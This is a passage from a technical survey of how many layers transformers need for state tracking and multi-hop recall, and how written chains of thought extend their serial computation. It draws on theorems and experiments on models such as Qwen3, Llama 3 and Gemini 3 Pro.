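Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the training length of 100 shuffles, then accuracy fell steeply. The models that only combined neighbours were generally more accurate on longer sequences. In the others, the even-or-odd part of the answer stayed correct at longer lengths than the arrangement itself. The number of layers is unlikely to explain the drop at 100, because going from 100 shuffles to 200 adds only one round. The models had probably learned a version of the method fitted to the training lengths.

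Merrill and Sabharwal separated depth from training length by training on sequences of up to 1,024 even moves of five objects. They varied the number of layers from 6 to 24 with vectors of 512 numbers, and recorded the last position at which a model was still at least 95% accurate. For the best run at each depth, the results fit the line

layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8.

By this formula, a model with 6 layers can track about 23 moves, one with 12 layers about 55, and one with 24 layers about 310. These are all well below 1,024, so the models failed at lengths they had seen in training. Doubling the length requires 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theoretical construction.

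When they instead kept six layers and widened the vectors from 128 numbers to 1,024, each doubling of the width added only about seven moves. Within the range they tested, extra layers helped much more than extra width. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 2^49 numbers to match the 24-layer one, but four widths are far too few to support that extrapolation. He and colleagues also found that transformers trained without written steps track shuffles only up to a length that grows with the number of layers.

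A sharp fall in accuracy on longer sequences can therefore mean either that a model has too few layers or that it learned a method that works only at lengths similar to those in training.

These experiments also made learning easier than it usually is, because the models received the correct arrangement after every move, whereas ordinary text seldom states every change as it happens. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate arrangements during training, transformers sometimes failed to learn the five-cup problem, while the recurrent network still succeeded.

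### Stories, boxes and variables

Language models are good at keeping track of people and things in stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), models reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters. More complicated situations lowered the accuracy of people and smaller models, but this effect disappeared in current models with 70 billion parameters. Stories are easier than cups in that the last sentence about a person is usually enough to place them. If Anna goes to the kitchen and later to the garden, attention can find the sentence about the garden however many moves came before it.

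Tasks in which objects are put into boxes and taken out again leave less room for this, because a box's contents depend on several operations together. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, on such a task. Accuracy fell unevenly from 91.5% to 55.3% as more operations affected the box in question. Some errors have other causes than losing track. Another model, CodeLlama-13B, had trouble giving "nothing" as an answer, and its accuracy doubled when the researchers left out boxes that ended up empty.

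Program code allows a closer comparison, since it contains everything from simple overwriting to the five-cup problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a test in which a model reads a list of assignments to variables and gives their final values. Each problem comes in four versions with the same number of variables and the same positions for the assignments:

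| Version | Typical instruction | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | let x = 4 | find the only value |
| Overwriting | x = 4, later x = 2 | find the last value |
| Increments | x = x + 5 | add up the changes, with wrap-around |
| Swaps | exchange x and y | follow a sequence of shuffles |

With five variables, the last row is the five-cup problem with new names and some overwriting mixed in. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, did well on fixed values and scored about 90% on overwriting when it had to choose among five answers. On swaps it did no better than chance at any length, even the shortest, eight assignments. This was its best result across six ways of writing the problem, including code and spreadsheet cells. A lack of layers is a poor explanation for failing at eight assignments, because three rounds of pairing would cover them.

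Small transformers trained only on StateBench could not fully learn swaps either, even at the lengths they were trained on. Their training examples gave only the final values, while those used by Liu, Li, Merrill and their colleagues gave the arrangement after every move. This may be why the StateBench models did worse.

Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026, did well on fixed values and overwriting. They fell to chance on both increments and swaps once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Models of this kind can write out their reasoning before they answer, so the scores do not isolate what they can do in one pass.

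The TC0 bound does not predict this pattern. Increments are a solvable problem, so constant depth is enough for them, yet the models failed on them too. Even for swaps, if there are only a few variables, an 80-layer network has enough layers to follow 262,144 updates by combining them in pairs, and a text of 64,000 tokens cannot contain that many. The models fail on lists much shorter than those the bound rules out, probably because they never learned a method in training that keeps working as the list grows.

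## Combining facts in a single pass

"What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from Dallas to Texas, and the second from Texas to Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity. It appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that answers immediately has to identify it internally and then use it to find the capital.

The two facts can come from the prompt, where attention has to locate them, or from the weights, if the model learned them in training. Theorists have mostly studied facts in the prompt, while most experiments concern facts in the weights.

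### One attention layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied prompts that contain all the facts. Such a prompt lists one function, g, for example the mother of each of n people. It then lists a second function, f, such as the profession of each mother, and ends with a query like "what is the profession of John's mother?" The answer is f(g(x)), where x is John. They proved that a single attention layer cannot answer every query of this kind if

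n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p,

where H is the number of heads, d is the number of entries in each head's output, and p is the number of bits per entry.

The proof compares the layer to a conversation between three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to name f(g(x)). All three know x. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace sends g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so she can't tell which value of f Xavier needs and has to describe the whole function. There are n^n possible functions, so a full description takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer bits, at least two functions produce the same message. Those functions differ on some input, and if g(x) is that input, Xavier can't know which answer is right.

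An attention head passes on information in the same way. Its output at the query is a ratio of two sums. The numerator adds the values from all positions, each multiplied by its exponentiated score, and the denominator adds the exponentiated scores. Faye can compute her own tokens' contribution to both sums. For each head, she sends Xavier d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator, for a total of H(d + 1)p bits. A layer that always answered correctly would therefore let Faye succeed with a message shorter than the task requires.

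For a layer with 96 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers at 16 bits, Faye's message has 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The left side of the inequality reaches this value at n ≈ 14,350, so the prompt has to list about 28,700 facts before the theorem applies. (Peng and colleagues call d the embedding dimension, but their proof counts the entries in one head's output. With the full vector length of 96 × 128 = 12,288, the threshold would be about 950,000.)

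If f and g are random, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short. This lower bound is close to zero just above the threshold, 18% at twice the threshold, and never more than one third.

The theorem does not rule out answering the Dallas question in one layer, even with all the facts in the prompt. The question's second function has only 50 entries, one for each state, and Faye can describe them in about 280 bits. The first function hardly matters, since the proof does not count Grace's message. Peng and colleagues note that the same argument applies to a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to come at the last token. That question needs only one fact, but the vector at the question mark does not yet contain the name "Einstein", so no head there can search for it.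 With two layers, the first can copy the name to the last position and the second can look it up. A bound on one layer therefore has little direct bearing on models with dozens of layers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to a single layer of a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network.

### Chains of lookups across many layers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied how many layers a chain of k lookups needs. In their task, a model reads a string of letters such as

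baebcabebdea

and starts from the last letter, a. The first hop goes back to the previous a and moves to the letter after it, which is b. The second hop starts at that b, goes back to the previous b and again moves one letter to the right, to c.

Each hop depends on the one before, as in the treasure hunt from the first section. Yet a transformer with one head per layer can make k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The first two layers find where one hop leads from every position in the string. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, as with the cup moves, by looking up the destination of each position's destination. Six layers are enough for 16 hops, and 11 for 1,000.

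Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and found the same limits. Models with four layers learned up to 4 hops, those with five learned up to 8, and those with six learned up to 16, the most tested. The trained models' attention patterns also resembled the intermediate destinations in the construction.

A depth proportional to log k is probably necessary as well as sufficient, at least for narrow models. The proof relies on a conjecture from parallel computing that many machines with limited memory need about log N rounds of messages to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. Recurrent networks do worse on this task, although they are good at state tracking. They need either at least k layers or, for a fixed number of hops, a memory that grows in proportion to the text, because they read the starting letter last and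 cannot go back to look for earlier occurrences of it.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) describes another kind of chain, for which the doubling method fails. Suppose every stop on a treasure hunt has several envelopes of different colours, each containing a different next location. The text describes the stops from the last stage of the hunt to the first, and only its final line states which colour to open at each stage. The attention mask prevents the positions that hold the clues from attending to that line, so they cannot combine clues in advance without preparing for every possible choice of colours.

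For a hunt with L stages, L + 1 narrow layers are enough. Chen and colleagues proved that L layers are not, unless the model's width grows as a power of the text length n. They go layer by layer, each time finding a large set of possible openings of the text that all have the same effect on the later positions. If the set is still large enough after L layers, it contains openings that require different answers, but the model gives the same answer to all of them. Without the mask, every position could attend to the colours, and a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough.

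This was the first such proof for models with several layers that didn't rely on an unproven conjecture. The proof depends on the mask, and Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proving a similar bound for transformers without a mask would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

The theorem shows that one extra layer can make an enormous difference in principle, but it applies only to inputs longer than any text that could exist. It requires H · d · p to be at most n^(2^(−4L)). Even for one layer with the dimensions used above, n would have to be about 10^85 tokens. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters would need a prompt of about 10^(10^34) tokens.

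### The order of facts in the weights

A prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas rarely includes the relevant facts, so the model has to recall from its weights that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Each layer has its own weights, and information moves only upwards through the layers, so if the model finds "Texas" in layer 15, it has to recall the capital in layer 16 or above. A model that can recall this capital only in layer 10 would answer "What is the capital of Texas?" correctly but fail the Dallas question. Facts in the prompt can be used more flexibly, because attention can look them up at many different layers.

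In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for this problem in six open models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

To find the layer at which the bridge appears, they took the vector at "Imagine" after a given layer and inserted it into a second run of the same model, in place of the vector at a placeholder. The prompt for that run was a list of names with short descriptions, ending in the placeholder. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the vector evidently represented him. The method recovered the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In correct answers from LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer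 appeared at the last token at layer 16.9. On average, the bridge appeared before the answer in all six models.

Biran and colleagues then selected questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the pass continue. This "back-patching" sends the vector through some layers a second time, so a fact in a lower layer becomes available after the bridge has appeared. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers led to the correct answer.

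This is good evidence that the order of lookups causes some failures. But a 32-layer model has 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, and the 66% counts a question as fixed if any pair works. A rule that chose the layers without knowing the answer would presumably fix fewer. The evidence from when the bridge appears is weaker. Biran and colleagues report that it generally appears later when the model answers wrongly, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier, and in a third the difference was only 0.2 layers.

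Longer chains fit the picture of one hop after another less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same method of reading vectors on questions with up to four hops, in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They found no reversal of the expected order on two-hop questions. But when Llama 3 answered four-hop questions correctly, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject's position at layer 5.6. This could not have happened if the model had worked out the hops strictly in order.

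Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve a lot of information related to the words in the question, including some from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects from it. An early answer would then come more from association than from completing the hops in order. The method often produces noise from early layers, but the reversal in Llama 3 remained after they filtered the results.

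Their data also show how often models fail to combine facts they know. Llama 3 8B got 41% of two-hop questions wrong when it knew both facts, and 59% of four-hop questions wrong when it knew all four. For GPT-J, an older model, the figures were 56% and 81%. In 2022, Press and colleagues named this failure rate the compositionality gap and found that it did not shrink as the GPT-3 models grew larger.

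### Memorised answers

A correct answer does not prove that a model made two lookups. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might answer Austin by association. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, from her name alone. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

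Biran and colleagues instead removed a question if the model still gave the right answer when they left out "Imagine" or "the performer of". This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. This filter would not catch an answer that the model had memorised for the complete question.

Invented facts solve this problem, because no training text can contain the combined answer. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts and then asked them two-hop questions. The models could answer accurately when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without written steps, they failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training.

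The mixed case matters most because it shows that a model can combine two facts internally without having memorised the result. The failure with two invented facts therefore can't come simply from having too few layers for two lookups. Fine-tuning may store all the new facts in much the same layers, so that the second lookup cannot follow the first, whereas a real fact that occurs in many texts might be available in several layers. Alternatively, a model may need to be trained on many different facts about a bridge entity before it can use that entity to link two facts. Neither explanation has strong support yet, though the title of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also suggests that the content of the original training matters.

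### Results from more recent models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, returned to real facts but linked them in ways that make memorised answers unlikely. Most of his questions use a number as the bridge. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Others use the number to pick out a state by the order in which it joined the union and ask for its motto, or to pick out the winner of an award in a given year and ask for the winner's birthday. Few texts would mention both ends of such a chain. Greenblatt also designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

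The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model extra positions to work with but no extra information. (A later section discusses why this helps.)

| Model and prompt | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with the numbers | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
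| Gemini 3 Pro, with the numbers | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4 (2023) scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge doesn't explain these failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing first.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because the service Greenblatt used has no way to switch off that model's reasoning. Instead, he wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimates that there is a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores. The near-chance results on four-hop questions support his estimate, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

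Given these results, the view that models need memorisation or shortcuts to answer two-hop questions without written steps is out of date. So is Leo Gao's suggestion in January 2023 that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao set two test questions for 2026. The first asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly 128 times out of 128. The second asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with the extra numbers in the prompt and 20% without them, while Opus 4.5 never did. On a larger set of questions like the second, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%.

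Greenblatt's results do not contradict the failure that Balesni and colleagues found, because he did not retest combinations of two invented facts. His results are also consistent with the theorems, which concern far longer inputs. The newest models he tested date from late 2025, and later ones may do better, although Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The results also depend on the choice of facts. On a set of more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

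In another test, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of years and Nobel Prize winners, so every fact it needed was in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Repeating text adds positions but no layers, so the network has enough layers for four lookups of this kind. This fits the idea that long chains are hard because the model must recall facts from its weights in the right order. The comparison isn't exact, since matching text against a table may take fewer layers than recalling a fact.

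In the other test, models had to recall several facts and add them up, for example the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. A model can recall these facts in parallel because neither lookup depends on the other. Models did better on sums of N facts than on chains of N hops, as we would expect if serial steps are limited. But the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected, so part of the difficulty seems to come from handling several facts at once, even when their order doesn't matter.

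## How written steps extend serial depth

A model that can write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers no longer has to find both Texas and Austin in a single pass. In the pass that produces the word "Texas", the lookup can finish as late as layer 15, or layer 60 in a deeper model, because the remaining layers only have to make the right token likely. In the next pass, "Texas" enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Even a model that can recall the capital of Texas only in layer 10 can now answer the question.

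Researchers call this kind of intermediate text a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Theorists such as Kolaitis and Sengupta usually assume that the model chooses each token deterministically. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe feeding a written result back into the first layer as resetting its depth to zero.

### Following the cups in writing

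The eight cup moves from the section on state tracking took three rounds of pairing in a single pass. A model can instead write down the order of the cups after every move, starting from ABCDE:

| Step | Move | Order the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21345 | BACDE |
| 2 | 23451 | ACDEB |
| 3 | 12354 | ACDBE |
| 4 | 32145 | DCABE |
| 5 | 51234 | EDCAB |
| 6 | 13245 | ECDAB |
| 7 | 21345 | CEDAB |
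| 8 | 12435 | CEADB |

To write the sixth order, the model needs only the current order, EDCAB, and the sixth move, 13245. If each order is one token, the current order is the last token in the text and is available from the first layer. Attention can find the right move by counting how many orders the model has already written, and the feedforward network can combine that move with the current order as it did when pairing moves. A few layers are enough for this, even at the thousandth move, because each pass only has to combine one order with one move.

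This takes longer, since eight moves now take eight passes, one after another. Mistakes also carry forward. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself finishes only 37% of 1,000-move chains without an error. Training on finished chains can still run in parallel, because the model has the correct earlier orders at every position and only has to predict the next one.

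### What a chain of a given length can compute

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021) that a transformer which reads back its own output can carry out any computation, given enough steps. As Ahvonen and colleagues note, the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that chains let transformers solve arithmetic and dynamic programming problems that they probably can't solve otherwise. (Dynamic programming solves a large problem by recording the answers to smaller ones.)

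Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the length of its chain. For an input of n tokens, they found:

| Number of written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Every task that a finite automaton can do, including the five cups |
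| About n² | Among other things, whether a directed path joins two points in a graph |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof for longer chains, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose head moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. Each written token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The next step depends on the symbol under the head, but the text contains only the changes to the tape, not the whole tape. To find that symbol, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then attends to the most recent step at which the head was on that square.

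Attention computes averages, so after i tokens it gives the head's position h only as the fraction h/i. Fractions from different steps have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Merrill and Sabharwal form the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and use layer normalisation to scale it to a fixed length. This removes the denominator, because (h, 1, −h, −1) scales to the same vector. If the fixed length is one, the dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 when the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find the match.

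A computation of t steps needs about t written tokens. A polynomial number of passes can't take a transformer outside P, because an ordinary computer can run each pass in polynomial time.

A logarithmic chain adds little in theory, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a problem for which it helps. Li and colleagues explain that if the vocabulary has two tokens, there are only n possible chains of length log₂ n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether every token in a chain is what the model would have produced after the tokens before it. Only one chain passes, and its last token is the answer. The circuit needs only constant depth, so the problem was already in TC0. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of 1,000, however, the circuit would have to check about 10^50 chains. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a real model gains nothing from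 ten written tokens, or from the single one that the Dallas question needs.

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can compute anything a circuit with T gates can compute by writing T tokens, up to a constant factor in the number of tokens. The model writes the output of one gate per token. The position vector at each token encodes the type of the next gate and where to find its two inputs, attention fetches the inputs, and the feedforward network combines them. The number of tokens doesn't depend on the circuit's depth, so T gates in sequence, where each gate needs the previous gate's output, take as many tokens as T gates in parallel. The result holds even at constant precision, where a transformer without a chain of thought can compute only functions in AC0. But the position vectors describe the circuit, so each input length needs its own set.

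A transformer benefits from reading back its own output only if it can track how far it has got, either from position vectors or from numbers precise enough to count with. Ahvonen and colleagues studied transformers with constant precision and no information about positions, and found that reading back their own output does not enlarge the set of inputs they can recognise. If such a model never stops, it ends up repeating a fixed cycle of tokens in which no token occurs twice. The cause is the rounding of sums described earlier, which prevents the model from keeping count.

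*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems with longer chains, even when the increase is small. If r(n) is at least the input length n, transformers with r(n)^1.01 steps can solve problems that those with r(n) steps can't, and any exponent above 1 works in place of 1.01. Merrill and Sabharwal's results already implied a larger gap, between r and r⁹ steps, because a theorem from 1965 shows that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The new proof narrows this gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes them longer and so allows longer chains. If r and r^1.01 steps were equally powerful, padding would extend the equality to r^1.02, then r^1.03, and eventually r⁹, which is impossible. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but it also doesn't identify a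 familiar problem that requires the extra steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may fail to find the weights these constructions use, and their proof also makes small changes to the standard design, such as letting each layer normalise only part of a vector. Li and colleagues tested learning on problems that probably have no shallow solution, including the five-cup problem and repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Their transformers did far better with a chain, especially those with few layers. With a chain, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. On the cups, models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five digits. In one comparison, the models without a chain were trained to predict the same running products, but the products were not fed back to them as input. These models still did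 worse than those with a chain, so the chain's advantage did not come only from more informative training data.

### How short a chain can be

Generating chains is slow and expensive, so developers try to shorten them. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer with hard attention needs a chain at least proportional to the length of the input to compute parity, multiply two numbers, find a median or decide whether a path joins two points. For each problem, they also found chains almost as short as this bound allows.

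Parity depends on every bit, but this alone doesn't prove that it needs a long chain, even though a hard-attention head copies from only one position at a time. Checking whether a string is all 1s also depends on every bit, and a single head can do it by looking for a 0. The proof for parity instead extends Hahn's argument from the section on single passes. Fixing a small share of the bits makes every vector in the network depend on at most c of the remaining bits. Fixing a further c · H · L bits for each written token, where H is the number of heads, then determines the whole chain. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, most bits are still free at this point but the answer can no longer change, which is impossible because flipping any one bit changes the parity.

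The bound can't apply to every real transformer, because soft attention with layer normalisation can compute parity without a chain. Trained models still seem to follow it. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits with chains that recorded every k-th running parity, and the models succeeded only up to about k = 3. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to input length.

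### The narrow channel between passes

A token carries about 17 bits, a tiny share of what the model computes. If each of the 2,048 numbers in the first section's example has 16 bits, the vector can hold about 1,900 times as much as a token, although not all of that is useful information.

One token is enough to record the order of five cups, because specifying one of 120 possible orders takes only about 7 bits. Twenty cups have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and specifying one takes about 61 bits, so a model that writes out the full order needs at least four tokens per move. It can use fewer if it writes only what changed and looks up the rest in earlier tokens, as a transformer imitating a Turing machine does.

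The next pass can also use the stored keys and values of earlier positions, but these don't carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom. Some designs feed back a whole vector instead of a token, as a later section explains. He and colleagues show that their theorems, described next, also cover these designs. Feeding back a vector could reduce the number of steps a task needs, but it wouldn't stop that number from growing with the input in tasks where it has to grow.

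### The ceiling of a task

The theorems so far concern the best possible transformer for a problem. He et al. ask what a particular trained model can still do without its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on random inputs. A circuit is shallow if its depth stays constant and its size grows at most polynomially with input length. The ceiling also limits models that write a fixed number of tokens, because ten passes through 100 layers make 1,000 layers, however long the input is.

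If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a TC0 circuit tracking five cups through a long sequence of the 60 even moves can do practically no better than blind guessing, which has an accuracy of 1/60. With all 120 moves, the circuit can count the odd ones and rule out half of the possible orders, so it can reach at least 1/60, compared with 1/120 for blind guessing. He and colleagues call a task serial when the highest accuracy such a circuit can reach is below 100%, and they prove three theorems about serial tasks.

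Suppose the chain is replaced with text that does not depend on what the model wrote, such as a row of dots or a restatement of the question. By the necessity theorem, accuracy then can't exceed the ceiling, however the model is trained, because a shallow process supplies the replacement and the model needs only one more pass to answer.

According to the depth theorem, no shallow process can closely imitate the chains a model writes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a task where shallow processes can reach at most 40%. Then the model and any shallow imitation must differ by at least 50 percentage points in the probability they give to some set of chains. If the imitation were closer, the model could answer from the imitated chains and beat the 40% ceiling. So nobody can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens without losing accuracy.

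Under the locality theorem, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain, since the model itself does so in one pass. The model does all the work that needs many successive steps while it writes the chain. The same reasoning applies to checking a chain in one pass. The cup table above is easy to check because each order must follow from the previous order and one move, so a circuit can check all the rows at once. If a chain skips a long series of moves, the checker would have to redo them, which it can't do in one pass.

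He and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers, most of them with four layers. With a chain, the models tracked the even moves perfectly at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with dots, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5% to 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains, scoring 71% to 80% on 32 moves with them and no better than guessing without them. Models trained to work without a chain could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

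Some of their results show that a drop in accuracy when the chain is removed does not prove that a task is serial. Addition modulo 60 can be solved by counting, and models trained without a chain solved it at length 128. Models trained with a chain fell to chance accuracy on the same problem when the chain was removed. The drop measures how much a given model relies on its chain, which can be far more than the task requires. On another solvable group, models without a chain reached only 25% accuracy because training did not find the shallow solution that would have reached 100%.

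Models that wrote only some of the running products in their chains failed completely, which He and colleagues take as evidence that the chain must grow with the input. But a four-layer model can follow about 30 moves in one pass, so it should have more than enough depth to combine two moves per written step. Training more likely explains the failure.

### Erasing and shuffling chains on mathematics problems

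He and colleagues then tested four open reasoning models from 2025: Qwen3-32B and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. After each model wrote its chain of thought, they edited it and forced the model to answer immediately.

Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. The remaining accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model. The loss was roughly the same for all model sizes. Models trained further with correct or random rewards behaved the same way.

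Cutting the chain short had an effect that depended on whether the answer had already appeared:

| Share of the chain kept | Qwen3-32B accuracy on the 2024 AIME | Answer already in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

For most problems, the answer first appears late in the chain of thought, and the models can't give it before then. So they do not seem to settle on an answer early and pad it with text.

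Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Their order may still have mattered when the model wrote them, because by the time of the shuffle the work is done and the model only has to find the sentence that states the result. Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. argue that the model would have to put the tokens back in order, which is serial work. A simpler explanation is that the shuffle removes the information about which number was the answer. The model also has little experience with scrambled text.

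The theorems give no prediction for these benchmarks because nobody knows the benchmarks' ceilings, although He and colleagues write that all their results match the theorems exactly. The benchmarks may not even have ceilings, since a ceiling is defined only for inputs that grow without limit, and a circuit for 500 fixed problems could simply store 500 answers. An accuracy of 33% after erasing shows that at least 33% of the problems need no chain. A different model, or the same model trained to answer directly, might answer more of them in one pass.

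The Qwen3 results on the cup problem support this doubt. He and colleagues described the even moves in words as rotations of an object. Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations with its full chain of thought, and no model got more than 3% right without one. As with the swaps in StateBench, the sequence is too short for a lack of layers to explain the failure. The models probably never learned to do the task in a single pass.

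An older experiment avoids part of the problem by training a model to answer without steps, rather than removing the steps from a model that relied on them. Kurtulush recounts that when Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in 2021, they trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer. It scored 5.2%, while the same model trained to write out the steps scored 20.6%.

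### Where written steps do not help

Kurtulush compared direct answers with chains in three open models from 2024, on up to 800 questions per benchmark. Each entry gives the accuracy without and then with a chain:

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
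| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Chains of thought helped greatly in mathematics and hardly at all on questions that mostly test knowledge. Direct answers became less accurate as the problems needed more successive steps, while accuracy with a chain stayed about the same. Sprague and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in a survey of more than 100 papers, that chains help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. They traced 95% of the gain on MMLU to questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

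The pattern fits a limit on serial depth, but other explanations remain. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark to a complexity class by judgement, and these classes often didn't match the labels another language model gave individual questions for the kind of computation they need. The ARC questions may also have been in the models' training data, in which case a high score without a chain of thought is weak evidence about how much serial computation the questions need.

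The programming results are the hardest to interpret. Without a chain, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 32-billion-parameter one. Reasoning ability doesn't easily explain this, which suggests that the format of the answers played a part. Models in the direct condition could also write up to 256 tokens, and each line of a program can build on earlier ones.

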